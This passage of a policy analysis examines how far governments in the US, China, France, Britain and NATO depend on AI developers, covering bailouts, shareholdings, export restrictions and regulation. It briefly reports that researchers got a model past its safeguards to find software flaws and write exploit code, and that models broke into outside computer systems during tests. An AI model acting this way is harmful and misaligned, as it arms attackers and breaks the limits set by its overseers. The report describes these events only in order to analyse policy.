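| Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 |
| A datacentre company that leases to Amazon | 0.61 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |
| A datacentre campus leased to CoreWeave | 2.90 |
| CoreWeave, on bonds with no collateral | 5.57 |

Lenders evidently do not treat CoreWeave's debt as if the government guaranteed it. *KI-Schulden* (2026) reports that in late November, insuring that debt against default for five years cost more than 13% of the insured sum each year. That price implies a 68% chance of default. Investors may still see some chance of a rescue, and if so, the insurance would have cost even more without that chance.

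Amazon and Microsoft earn enough from older businesses to explain their low borrowing rates, so those rates are not evidence of an implicit government guarantee. Of the two datacentre borrowers, the one with Amazon as its tenant pays a much lower interest rate than the one with CoreWeave, so investors seem to care about which company pays the rent. The two sites may differ in other ways, but the gap looks more like trust in Amazon than in the government.

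OpenAI is harder to study because other companies have done much of its borrowing. Warren notes that by late 2025 its partners had taken on almost $100 billion of debt to build datacentres for it, while OpenAI had comparatively little debt of its own. Oracle and CoreWeave could also borrow more cheaply if investors believed the government would save OpenAI, since their customer would keep paying. An analyst could therefore compare Oracle's borrowing costs with those of a financially similar company that does not depend on OpenAI.

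A government can also rescue a company without repaying its lenders, for example through a prearranged bankruptcy. High borrowing costs are therefore evidence that lenders expect losses, which they may do even if they think the company will survive.

### No bailout, a public cloud or nationalisation?

The AI Now Institute wants the government to refuse a bailout and believes that one has already begun. It counts subsidies, government shareholdings, official help with selling AI abroad, and the faster use of AI in government as part of that bailout. But the institute defines a bailout as support that prevents a collapse, and most of this help went to companies that were growing.

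The legal scholar Cheryl Block distinguished overt bailouts, such as cash or loan guarantees, from covert ones, such as tax relief or looser rules for a struggling business. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer apply her idea to a bill that the Senate passed in November 2026 to speed up energy and datacentre projects. They also point to financial regulators' decision that summer to exempt some datacentre debt from important requirements. It is hard to tell whether such measures are rescues, because the government might have adopted them for a healthy industry too. But an analyst who looks only for public spending could miss a rescue.

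Scherer also wrote the Open Markets Institute's report, in which he proposes leaving failing developers to the bankruptcy courts. For banks, he suggests a faster process in which the lenders immediately become the owners. Part of his case is that generative AI has little military value, a claim he bases partly on Pentagon-sponsored tests from 2023 and 2024. The Pentagon has used these models heavily since then, which makes the claim hard to defend but does not prove that the models are reliable. His argument for bankruptcy does not depend on the claim, because a court can sell a valuable model to someone who will keep using it.

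The economist Gerald Epstein tells Polychroniou in *Taxpayers Must Not Be on the Hook* that he would refuse to help the developers' creditors as well as the developers. In a crisis like that of 2008, the creditors would be harder to refuse, since they could include pension funds and insurers.

Ramzanali also opposes a bailout but wants Congress to plan for a crash now, because laws written in a panic tend to be narrow. He distinguishes a crash that mainly hurts technology companies, like the one in 2000, from one that spreads through the economy, like the one in 2008. In either case, he would have the government turn abandoned datacentres into a public cloud and pay for useful research that companies stop funding. He would also expand unemployment insurance and create public jobs. If the government did help any company, he would want the public to get something in return, such as shares.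 One difficulty with the public cloud is that AI chips age quickly, so the buildings and their power connections might soon be worth more than the servers.

Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders would save the most. Their plan is for the government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them, and to separate the companies' research from their computing. The research operations would become something like the national laboratories, overseen by Congress, and local or regional utilities would run the computing. Investors would get no generous payout, and staff would earn civil-service pay.

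This plan has two weaknesses. Researchers who could earn far more at Google might leave, taking much of the developer's value with them. Schneier and Sanders also argue that the leading models are nearly interchangeable and that free ones are only months behind. If so, the government would have less reason to buy these developers, because it could use another company's model or a free one. They can reply that a public laboratory would serve aims that no private company has, such as openness, but that argument supports public AI in general and does not require taking over OpenAI or Anthropic.

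| Response | Company | Models | Staff | Datacentres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantee or cash | Survives under its owners | Stay with the company | Mostly keep their jobs | Stay in use |
| Ordinary bankruptcy (Open Markets Institute) | May close, or continue under new owners | Go to a buyer or the new owners | May move to rivals | Go to new owners or tenants |
| Public cloud (Ramzanali) | Gets no bailout | Not part of the plan, though public research continues | Get unemployment pay or public jobs | Become public if abandoned |
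| Nationalisation (Schneier and Sanders) | Becomes a public agency | Become public | May stay, at lower pay | Run like public utilities |

Each of these plans could save more of the company than the Pentagon needs, because the Pentagon's own copies of a model could keep running after a bankruptcy. The government could hire a small team of the company's engineers to fix faults and adapt the model to new tasks, and let the rest of the company fail.

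## What do the same signs show outside the United States?

The US government can choose among several domestic frontier developers. Most other governments have one or none, so a contract or shareholding can mean something different there. China's government has invested in DeepSeek, one of the country's leading developers, but could probably replace it. France supports the Paris company Mistral largely to reduce French dependence on American developers. The British government and NATO own no part of the American companies whose models they use, but they could lose all those models at once if the US government restricted exports.

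### China's stakes in DeepSeek

DeepSeek took no outside investment until June 2026, when it raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, supplied about 20 billion yuan. Other investors had to invest through a partnership he manages, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. The only exception was a government-backed AI fund, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* reports that the fund invested about $150 million directly, has voting rights and is exempt from the five-year restriction on selling.

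That was 2% of the money raised and would have bought at most 0.3% of the company, far too little to outvote Liang. But the government's fund got better terms than the technology company Tencent, which invested much more. This suggests that officials wanted some influence over DeepSeek, though it does not show that any ministry needs its models.

State-owned companies put in far more money that autumn. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* describes a second round in October, worth nearly $16 billion, with investors including some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. DeepSeek has not disclosed the amount, but Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* identifies the investors from company registration records. They own 17.3% of DeepSeek through a shared investment vehicle. The table lists the five largest,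 with their contributions estimated by assuming the round raised 105.5 billion yuan, the last reported target.

| Investor | Share of the round | Approximate sum | Indirect stake in DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 9.6% | 10.1 billion yuan | 1.7% |
| CATL, a battery maker | 9.6% | 10.1 billion yuan | 1.7% |
| China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company | 7.7% | 8.1 billion yuan | 1.3% |
| An arm of Citic Securities, a state-backed broker | 7.7% | 8.1 billion yuan | 1.3% |
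| Monolith, a venture capital firm | 7.2% | 7.6 billion yuan | 1.2% |

State-owned China Mobile invested about $1.2 billion in DeepSeek, roughly eight times as much as the national fund. China Mobile sells cloud services and may have had ordinary commercial reasons to invest, so an analyst should count state-owned companies separately from government funds. Adding them together would make the government look more committed to DeepSeek than the records prove.

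China can also get control with very little money. Since 2021 a state-backed company has owned 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, with the right to appoint one of its three directors. The government acquired this "special management share" before ByteDance launched Doubao, its popular chatbot, when the company was important mainly for its video and news apps. Like the American golden share in U.S. Steel, the share is evidence of control.

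China's local governments support computing more broadly. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that at least 17 Chinese cities had promised vouchers to help AI start-ups rent computing power. In November 2025 it reported that some provinces were cutting electricity bills by up to half for datacentres that used Chinese chips. Many companies can claim this help, so it is no better evidence of dependence on one developer than a Texas tax exemption. The chip condition suggests that officials are more worried about relying on Nvidia than on any one AI developer.

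If DeepSeek closed tomorrow, Chinese agencies could turn to models from Alibaba, ByteDance and several smaller companies. They could also keep using DeepSeek's existing models, though they would get no new versions. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough hardware can download the models and run them without the company's help. Its V4 model runs on Huawei's chips, so the agencies would not need American hardware to use it. Huawei may be harder for China to replace than DeepSeek.

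### Why does France support Mistral?

Mistral is the only European developer with models near the frontier, but as of March 2026 no benchmark put it level with the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Techzine's *After Pentagon deal, OpenAI sets its sights on NATO*. Mistral expects its annual recurring revenue to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to Mint's *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet*. Anthropic's annualized sales were about 80 times that in October.

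The French government buys from Mistral. *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026) reported in June that the government had barred state employees from using ChatGPT and similar tools in order to protect sensitive data. On the day of the ban, the government launched an assistant that runs on Mistral's models for about one million of the state's 2.6 million employees. Boursorama's *Fonction publique* puts the cost at €700,000, or 70 cents per person. As with the $1 deals in Washington, the cost would be a tiny part of the budget even if staff came to rely on the tool every day.

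The French government had already tried to build its own alternative, a tool called Albert, but a trial in 48 public service centres failed. This is some evidence that France needs an outside supplier, but Albert was a tool for advising the public, and the state might still be able to build an assistant for its own staff.

A larger purchase followed in September, when Mistral won a €6 million deal to put its engineers inside ministries in 2026 and 2027. They will work first on cybersecurity, mass court cases and fraud. KultureGeek's *La France renforce son accord avec Mistral pour l'IA dans les ministères* reports that the government invited competing offers and that the deal is not exclusive. France could hire a second developer for the same work, but switching later may be more expensive if Mistral's engineers spend two years connecting its models to court and tax systems.

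#### The defence contract

France's armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with Mistral on 16 December 2025, setting the terms for later orders. The agreement lasts three years and has no published value, according to The Insider's *Минобороны Франции заключило трехлетний контракт с ИИ-стартапом Mistral AI*. All the armed forces can use it, and so can public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission. Mistral will adapt its models to defence data and run them on French infrastructure, according to CNA's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*.

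The French armed forces ministry had a working alternative for routine tasks before it signed its framework agreement with Mistral. Its own platform, GenIAl, offers a chatbot, translation and summaries, and passed 100,000 users at the end of 2025. It runs on the ministry's computers and uses open-weight models that staff regularly replace with newer ones, according to LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI*. The ministry therefore has practice at changing models without moving its users to a new service. The Mistral agreement covers more demanding military work, for which the ministry may not have a substitute ready.

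In June 2026 France's defence minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an "essential security interest". European law lets governments use exceptional purchasing procedures for such interests, and Vautrin said that some purchases would take weeks instead of months. The declaration covers AI built into systems that use force or prevent its use, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Officials said they wanted speed, access to the best technology and trusted suppliers. A purchase from Mistral without competition would suggest that the company is hard to replace only if officials had no other supplier they could trust.

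France's arms procurement agency is trying to make its suppliers easier to replace. La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reports that the agency is rewriting its contract clauses to require open architectures, which let engineers replace one company's component with another's without rebuilding the whole system.

#### Public money and American chips

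Public investors joined the €3 billion funding round that Mistral announced in September 2026, which valued the company at more than €21 billion. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists the state investment bank Bpifrance and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg among them. Samsung led the round, and the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund was one of two co-leaders, according to *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026). Mistral did not break the total down by investor, so it would be wrong to describe the whole €3 billion as state support.

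Bpifrance is also one of seven banks behind an $830 million loan for Mistral's datacentre near Paris. The others include La Banque Postale, another public bank, and private lenders such as HSBC. The Decoder's *Mistral AI borrows 830 million dollars to operate a new data center* describes the debt as risky because Mistral is unlikely to make a profit soon. The private banks' participation makes a large subsidy less likely, although they may have joined because the state was involved.

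The datacentre will hold 13,800 Nvidia chips, so Mistral depends on the United States even as it reduces France's dependence on American developers. La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) reports that Microsoft, another American company and one of Mistral's largest future customers, has agreed to use part of its European computing capacity in a deal worth several billion dollars. If Washington stopped exports of Nvidia chips to France, the installed ones would keep working, but Mistral would struggle to add more. France has gained time to adjust, which matters a good deal under the stoppage test, but it is not fully independent.

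Mistral is indispensable to France only if France needs a European developer. No other European developer is currently its equal, but if any adequate model will do, the ministries could download a Chinese or American open-weight model and run it on their own machines. French officials clearly want a European developer for sensitive work, but they do not require one everywhere, since the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has access to OpenAI's specialised cyber models.

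Other Europeans may not regard a French supplier as their own. France failed to win EU funding for Arcadia, a military AI programme involving Mistral and the defence company Thales, because the project seemed too French, according to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026).

South Korea is supporting its AI industry without choosing a single national champion or treating any one company as impossible to replace. In August 2025 its science ministry selected five teams, led by companies including Naver and LG, to build national models with government support. It planned to eliminate teams in stages until two remained. In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because Naver's model used a component from a Chinese model.

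### Britain's agreements and NATO's tokens

The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI that July and Google DeepMind in December. They promise cooperation on subjects such as public services, research and AI security. Because they are not legally binding and do not commit the government to buying anything, they are evidence of political interest rather than dependence.

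In June 2025 the Guardian reported that Humphrey, a set of AI tools for British civil servants, ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The government said it paid for the models by use through existing cloud contracts and could change them as better ones appeared. This arrangement should keep switching times short, but it also hides the spending, as purchases through cloud companies do in the United States.

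NATO's use of OpenAI looks much larger. The alliance's communications agency, NCIA, has used up to 300 billion tokens a month for cyber defence, according to Help Net Security's *NATO’s AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026). Tokens are the units of text that models read and write, often parts of words. At roughly three-quarters of an English word per token, 300 billion tokens is about 225 billion words.

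The 225 billion words are a "raw" count of all text going in and coming out, not the amount that people at NATO read or write. A program that checks software for flaws may process the same code many times. If one review covers a million tokens of code and the model processes it 100 times, 3,000 such reviews would account for the entire month. The figure is also a maximum, so an ordinary month may be much lower.

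Token counts are also hard to convert into spending. At an illustrative price of $2 per million, 300 billion tokens would cost $600,000, but NATO's actual price is not public. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, the company has committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and other help for defenders of essential services around the world. If NATO receives such discounts, its bill would understate its use even further.

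NATO does not appear to have tied itself to OpenAI. Dylan Browne, the head of NATO's NCIA, said that studying the agency's token use would help it "evaluate competing solutions", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. The European Union's cyber agency already uses models from several developers. With CERT-EU, which protects EU institutions, it ran models from OpenAI and others on 27 software projects. The software's maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them. A breakdown by model would show how many flaws the agencies would have missed without OpenAI's models.

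### Why is it riskier to depend on a foreign developer?

A foreign customer can lose access to an AI model if either the developer or the developer's government cuts it off. In June 2026, for example, the US government imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's most advanced models, although the company objected. A British ministry could lose access even if it had a valid contract, a willing supplier and plenty of money.

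A foreign government also has fewer ways to respond when it loses access to an American model. When the Pentagon banned Claude, the White House could exempt the National Security Agency because the ban was its own policy. Britain could only ask Washington for an exemption. It also could not use a law like the Defense Production Act to make an American company keep supplying a model that US law forbade the company to export.

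Buying from several American developers gives little protection against this. If a government divides its work equally among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the concentration index is about 3,300 by company but 10,000 by supplier's country, the same as with a single supplier. The country figure is the relevant one for a risk that could affect all three companies on the same day.

How the government runs the model also matters. A ministry that reaches a model over the internet loses it when access ends, but one that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep using it while it looks for a replacement. In a crisis, a Mistral model may therefore be more useful to France than a more capable one from OpenAI.

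The risk is smaller for NATO than for its individual members, because the United States belongs to the alliance and would weaken its own defences by cutting off NCIA. A single European government in a trade dispute with Washington has less protection. Techzine argues that governments using American models need an exit strategy. A useful one would name the replacement model, the computers it would run on and how many weeks the move would take.

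### Gulf investors own shares without needing the firm

Investors from the Gulf own parts of two American developers. MGX, a state-backed investment company in Abu Dhabi, contributed to the $11 billion OpenAI raised in November 2026. In February, Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, invested $3 billion in xAI. Nairametrics reports that this investment should convert into shares in SpaceX.

If OpenAI failed, MGX would lose money, but no government office in Abu Dhabi would stop working because of that loss. The same is true of Humain's $3 billion stake in xAI. Saudi Arabia could come to depend on xAI in another way, since Humain and xAI agreed in late 2025 to build datacentres in the kingdom and make Grok widely available there. To judge that dependence, an analyst would need to know which Saudi agencies then used Grok and whether they had an alternative, neither of which can be learned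 from the size of the stake.

These investments are better evidence of what the developers need than of what the governments need. OpenAI originally wanted at least $30 billion from the round and cut its target as investors became more cautious. Gulf money was useful to it whether or not Gulf governments used ChatGPT.

### Which signs compare well across countries?

| Sign | How well it compares | Main difficulty |
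|---|---|---|
| Contract values | Poorly | France does not publish the value of its defence agreement with Mistral, Britain buys through cloud companies, and NATO's figure is in tokens. |
| Buying without competition | Fairly well for civilian work | Governments have different exemptions, especially for defence. |
| Datacentre support | Poorly without conversion | A tax exemption, a public bank's loan and a computing voucher are different kinds of help. |
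| State shareholdings | Well for size, poorly for control | Votes and vetoes vary, and state-owned companies may invest for commercial reasons. |
| Ability to switch | Best, where anyone has measured it | Governments rarely publish switching times or lists of approved replacements. |

The best starting point for civilian contracts in the European Union is Tenders Electronic Daily, the EU's online register of larger public purchases. Its award notices usually include the number of offers, which was missing from the copied record of OpenAI's Pentagon agreement. Defence purchases for which a government claims an essential security interest may not appear there. China publishes notices of many civilian purchases but keeps most of its military buying secret, so a low count of Chinese defence contracts with DeepSeek would be very weak evidence that the military buys little from the company.

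Support for datacentres can be compared across countries by estimating how much each recipient saves. If the public banks' involvement lowered the interest rate on Mistral's $830 million loan by one percentage point, the subsidy would be $8.3 million in the first year. That would be less than half the size of a $20 million annual tax cut in Michigan, but comparing the full loan with the tax cut would make the French support look about 40 times larger.

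It helps to record a government's percentage shareholding, its votes and any veto in separate columns. China has a small stake in DeepSeek and Washington has a much larger one in Intel, but the sizes alone are weak evidence of which government has more influence.

France may soon have better information on dependence than most countries. In June 2026 the government instructed UGAP, its central purchasing body, to help public buyers identify and reduce their critical dependencies. By mid-2027 UGAP must consider where suppliers come from, where they make their products and who owns them, according to ChannelNews' *L’Etat français déploie Mistral AI auprès d’un million de fonctionnaires*. These criteria would show whether a supplier is foreign, but not how hard it would be to replace. If UGAP and other governments also recorded how long each agency would need to switch suppliers, analysts could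 compare the figures directly, even between countries with different rules on contracts and ownership.

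## Does dependence give the firm power over the state, or the state power over the firm?

In 2026 the US government had the upper hand over frontier developers when it regulated particular models, but less of an advantage when it bargained with them as a customer. In June it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models and persuaded OpenAI to delay a model. But its general rules for AI stayed voluntary, and the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly accepted Anthropic's limits on a model the agency could not quickly replace.

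Officials took their toughest step, restricting the models, mainly because hackers might misuse them. That risk would have worried officials even if no agency had been a customer, so the government's dependence on these companies does not explain the restrictions very well.

### Two predictions

In Emerson's theory of dependence, a supplier's power over a customer equals the customer's dependence on it. If that holds for AI, we would expect regulators to be lenient with a developer that the government cannot replace, and the developer to set the terms of its contracts.

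The opposite prediction is that a state dependent on a developer will direct the developer's releases, exports and permitted uses. A government has legal powers that an ordinary customer lacks, and if officials cannot do without a product, they have a strong reason to control who makes it and who gets it.

Dependence can give the firm and the state power over each other. A city cannot do without its electricity company, so the state sets the company's prices, and the company works hard to influence the officials who set them.

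### Why did Anthropic switch off two models for everyone?

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend against hackers. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including those on its own staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

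The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 point out software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outsiders also doubted the danger. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability normal for any model built to write secure code.

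Officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns, according to people cited by Fortune (2026). On 26 June they let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June they lifted the controls altogether. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models, along with staff and computing power to help with the tests.

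This is strong evidence of state control, because within hours the government stopped sales of a product with hundreds of millions of users and then decided who would get it back first. But it only weakly supports the claim that dependence leads to control, since the Pentagon was already well on the way to replacing Anthropic's models.

Some NSA staff lost access to Mythos 5 too, which hurt the parts of government that still relied on Anthropic. The more an agency needs a model, the harder it is for officials to shut that model down, though they can still control who else gets it.

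### Was OpenAI's delay voluntary?

*Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of House members asked the administration on 18 June whether Anthropic's rivals should expect similar treatment. They had a partial answer within a week, when two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. According to *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its release.

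OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June. It had expected to stagger the release, but not to need the government's approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports.

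Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the delay as voluntary, in contrast to the order Anthropic received. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) mentions only a government "request" and says such a process should not "become the long-term default". But a source in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* claims officials cautioned the company against releasing the model without approval. The government had also just forced a rival's models offline. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it had good reason to expect an order if it did.

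The two companies lost similar amounts of time. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited release, though OpenAI might have limited the release for some of that time anyway.

Anthropic received an order, while OpenAI received a request. The Pentagon was leaving Anthropic and turning to OpenAI, which could explain OpenAI's gentler treatment, but timing is at least as good an explanation, because Fable 5 was already public and GPT-5.6 was not. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. A better test would compare two developers with the same flaw at the same stage of release, only one of which the government relied on.

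### Do these controls amount to soft nationalisation?

"Soft nationalisation" is when a state gradually gains control over a company without a change of ownership. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, set out the idea in a 2024 report on American AI companies. They expected the government to adopt one policy after another, as its security concerns grew, until it had enough control. Shareholders would keep the profits and losses, but officials would gain a say in what the companies built and who could use it. Cheng and Katzke thought an outright takeover was unlikely.

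The government had begun to gain this kind of influence before the June restrictions. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, examine their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements and renegotiated them. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* notes that the agreements gave officials influence at a stage that companies had controlled almost entirely.

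On 2 June, ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on testing. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this process:

1. The director of the NSA uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
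3. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing, but this did little to protect Anthropic because officials used export-control law instead. After the events of June, developers would probably agree with the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), which called the order a voluntary framework with "mandatory implications".

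Many regulators can stop the sale of a dangerous product, and nobody calls the drug industry nationalised. The better question is whether controls pile up and outlast the emergencies that prompted them. An analyst could list the decisions that a developer cannot make without officials' agreement and update the list every year. Five would be a reasonable start:

- when to release a model
- which customers get it first
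- whether foreigners may buy it
- whether foreign employees may work with it
- what the military may do with it

In June 2026 officials decided or strongly influenced the first four for Anthropic, OpenAI or both. By mid-July the companies had regained most of that freedom but had also accepted closer testing of future models. This is some evidence for soft nationalisation, though one summer is too short to show a trend.

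Anthropic has told investors that similar restrictions could return, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Its prospectus also lists possible nationalisation among the political risks, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Companies have legal reasons to warn investors about even remote dangers, so the warnings do not show that Anthropic thinks nationalisation is likely.

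### Could the developers capture their regulators?

A firm may also gain power over the state through regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Capture may also happen unintentionally, when the companies alone have the expertise the agency needs.

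CAISI is exposed to this risk. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but an expert quoted in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) says it lacks the staff and computing power of the companies it tests. The staff and "significant compute allocation" that Anthropic has promised would help fill the gap, but CAISI would then rely on Anthropic for the means to test Anthropic's products. If Anthropic supplied half of CAISI's computing power, an evaluator who planned to publish a damaging result would know that half of next year's tests depended on Anthropic's goodwill, even if Anthropic never mentioned it. CAISI could make this risk measurable by publishing the share of its computing power that comes from developers.

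The testing order may be an example of industry influence. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Trump said he postponed it because he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead over China, PBS reports.

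The White House then worked out the details of the testing framework with the companies and kept those details secret. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders cannot judge whether the tests are strict or suit some developers better than others.

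In September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. They promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside assessments and oversight by an independent board committee. Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". It has no legal force, as ABP Live's *AI Gets New Name* points out.

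We would expect light rules like these if the industry had power over the government. But they apply equally to developers that agencies use heavily and those they barely use, so they don't show that any one company is indispensable. Not all developers want light rules, either. Anthropic supports a law that would let the government block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and fair. Strict rules don't rule out regulatory capture, though, because large companies can benefit from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

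### Is the Federal Trade Commission going easy on them?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has been willing to investigate companies that supply the government. On 30 September it disclosed an investigation of the AI industry that covers OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a research group that both companies have used to analyse safety incidents, including some in which models broke into outside computer systems during tests. Two weeks later the FTC sent each company a document request more than 50 pages long, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). It demanded records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy.

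On 26 October, the day Anthropic published its prospectus, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives (Curi 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). By early November it had not brought a case against either company. An investigation takes up a company's time and worries investors, but what the FTC does if it finds a breach is a better test of its leniency.

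The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that companies must answer for harm their chatbots cause. He also co-chairs a White House task force on AI, which Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes as more concerned with American leadership than with regulation. His two jobs could conflict if a penalty threatened to slow a leading developer.

Anthropic told investors that it expected to remain under disproportionate government scrutiny. The FTC's record gives that complaint limited support. In September 2025 the agency opened an inquiry into how chatbots affect children, and Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025) lists OpenAI, but not Anthropic, among the seven companies involved. OpenAI has therefore faced both that inquiry and the current one, although the FTC would not confirm whether it had demanded testimony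 from OpenAI's executives in the current one.

State governments are a useful comparison because they do not rely on these developers for national defence. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT for children, and California's attorney general sued it in November over its testing practices. If states keep winning cases over conduct that federal agencies had ignored, federal leniency would become a more convincing explanation for the agencies' inaction.

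### Who sets the contract terms?

Contract disputes are a better test of a developer's power, because each side can withhold something the other wants. Three disputes from 2026 suggest that the outcome depends on whether the government has an alternative.

| Developer and customer | What the government wanted | What happened | Could it use another model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | "All lawful uses" of Claude | Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon replaced Claude. | Yes, within about seven months |
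| OpenAI and the Pentagon | A model with "minimal refusal rates" | OpenAI says it rejected the wording and the Pentagon removed it. | Partly. Claude was in use, but the Pentagon was in dispute with Anthropic. |
| Anthropic and the NSA | "Any lawful use" of Mythos | The draft contract reportedly left the demand out. | Reportedly not until it had newer chips |

In its two disputes with Anthropic, the government held out when it could switch suppliers but apparently gave way over nearly the same demand when it could not. This is the clearest support from 2026 for the idea that dependence gives a developer power. However, it rests partly on anonymous accounts of an unfinished contract, and the White House may have compromised for other reasons.

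OpenAI's dispute is harder to judge, because it is not certain which text the two sides signed. Biddle reports that The Intercept had asked only for final contracts and that none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. But a Pentagon official told him that there might be "wires crossing" between those papers and the real agreement.

In July OpenAI published three limits that it says are in its Pentagon contracts. They prohibit mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", Broadband Breakfast reports. Written limits like these can make a developer look more powerful than it is, because a contract could include them and still require a model that rarely refuses. The limits restrict what soldiers and officials may do, but they don't by themselves make the model refuse a prohibited request. If the model seldom refused, OpenAI would have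 to rely on the Pentagon to obey the contract, and it might be unable to see a breach on a classified network.

### Four measures

The same kinds of evidence can be collected for any developer, and each would look different depending on which side had the power.

| Measure | If dependence gives the developer power | If it leads the state to take control |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement compared with similar firms | Officials act later, or impose smaller penalties, after similar incidents. | Officials act at least as quickly and demand a say in later releases. |
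| Exemptions | The developer escapes rules that bind its rivals. | Agencies and approved customers keep access while officials restrict everyone else. |
| People changing jobs | Officials who made favourable decisions go to work for the developer, or its former staff write the rules. | Officials influence the developer's security appointments, or place their own people there. |
| Contract disputes | The agency drops its demand and keeps buying. | The developer drops its limits and keeps selling. |

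Analysts can compare how regulators treat the government's main AI supplier and other developers only when the incidents are similarly serious. If regulators opened cases after eight of ten such incidents at developers the government hardly used, but after two of ten at its main supplier, the gap would suggest leniency. Analysts should also record how many days officials took to act, and express any fine as a percentage of the company's revenue.

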